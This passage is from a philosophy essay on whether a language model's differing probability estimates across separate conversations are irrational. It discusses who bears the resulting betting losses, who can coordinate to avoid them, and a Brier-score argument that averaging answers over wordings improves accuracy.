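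When a woman makes both trades for herself, she holds the credences and also bears the loss, so the loss shows that her credences work against her own interests. Hedden would still deny that this makes her irrational if she made the trades at different times. With fresh conversations, whoever loses the money is separate from whatever holds the credences, so the loss is weaker evidence about the rationality of either conversation. But if the weights hold the credences, the same weights are behind both trades, and their credences conflict just as much whoever loses the money.

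The two conversations can't coordinate, but the user and the company can do something about the loss. The user could ask both questions in one conversation, and the company could save the first estimate or train the model to respond the same way to both wordings. On Easwaran and Stern's account, the pressure to be consistent comes partly from the ability to coordinate, so that pressure would fall mainly on the user and the company.

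They also have a reason to want consistent answers when nobody is betting. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, squares the difference between a credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Credences of 0.8 and 0.5 have a total score of 0.29 if the bridge opens by June and 0.89 if it doesn't. If both credences were 0.65, the totals would be 0.245 and 0.845, which are lower, and so more accurate, in both cases. Easwaran and Stern report an argument by Moss that two people who measure accuracy in the same way should split the difference like this. Averaging a model's answers over several wordings could therefore give a user a more accurate estimate on the whole, even if none of the answers reflected a credence.
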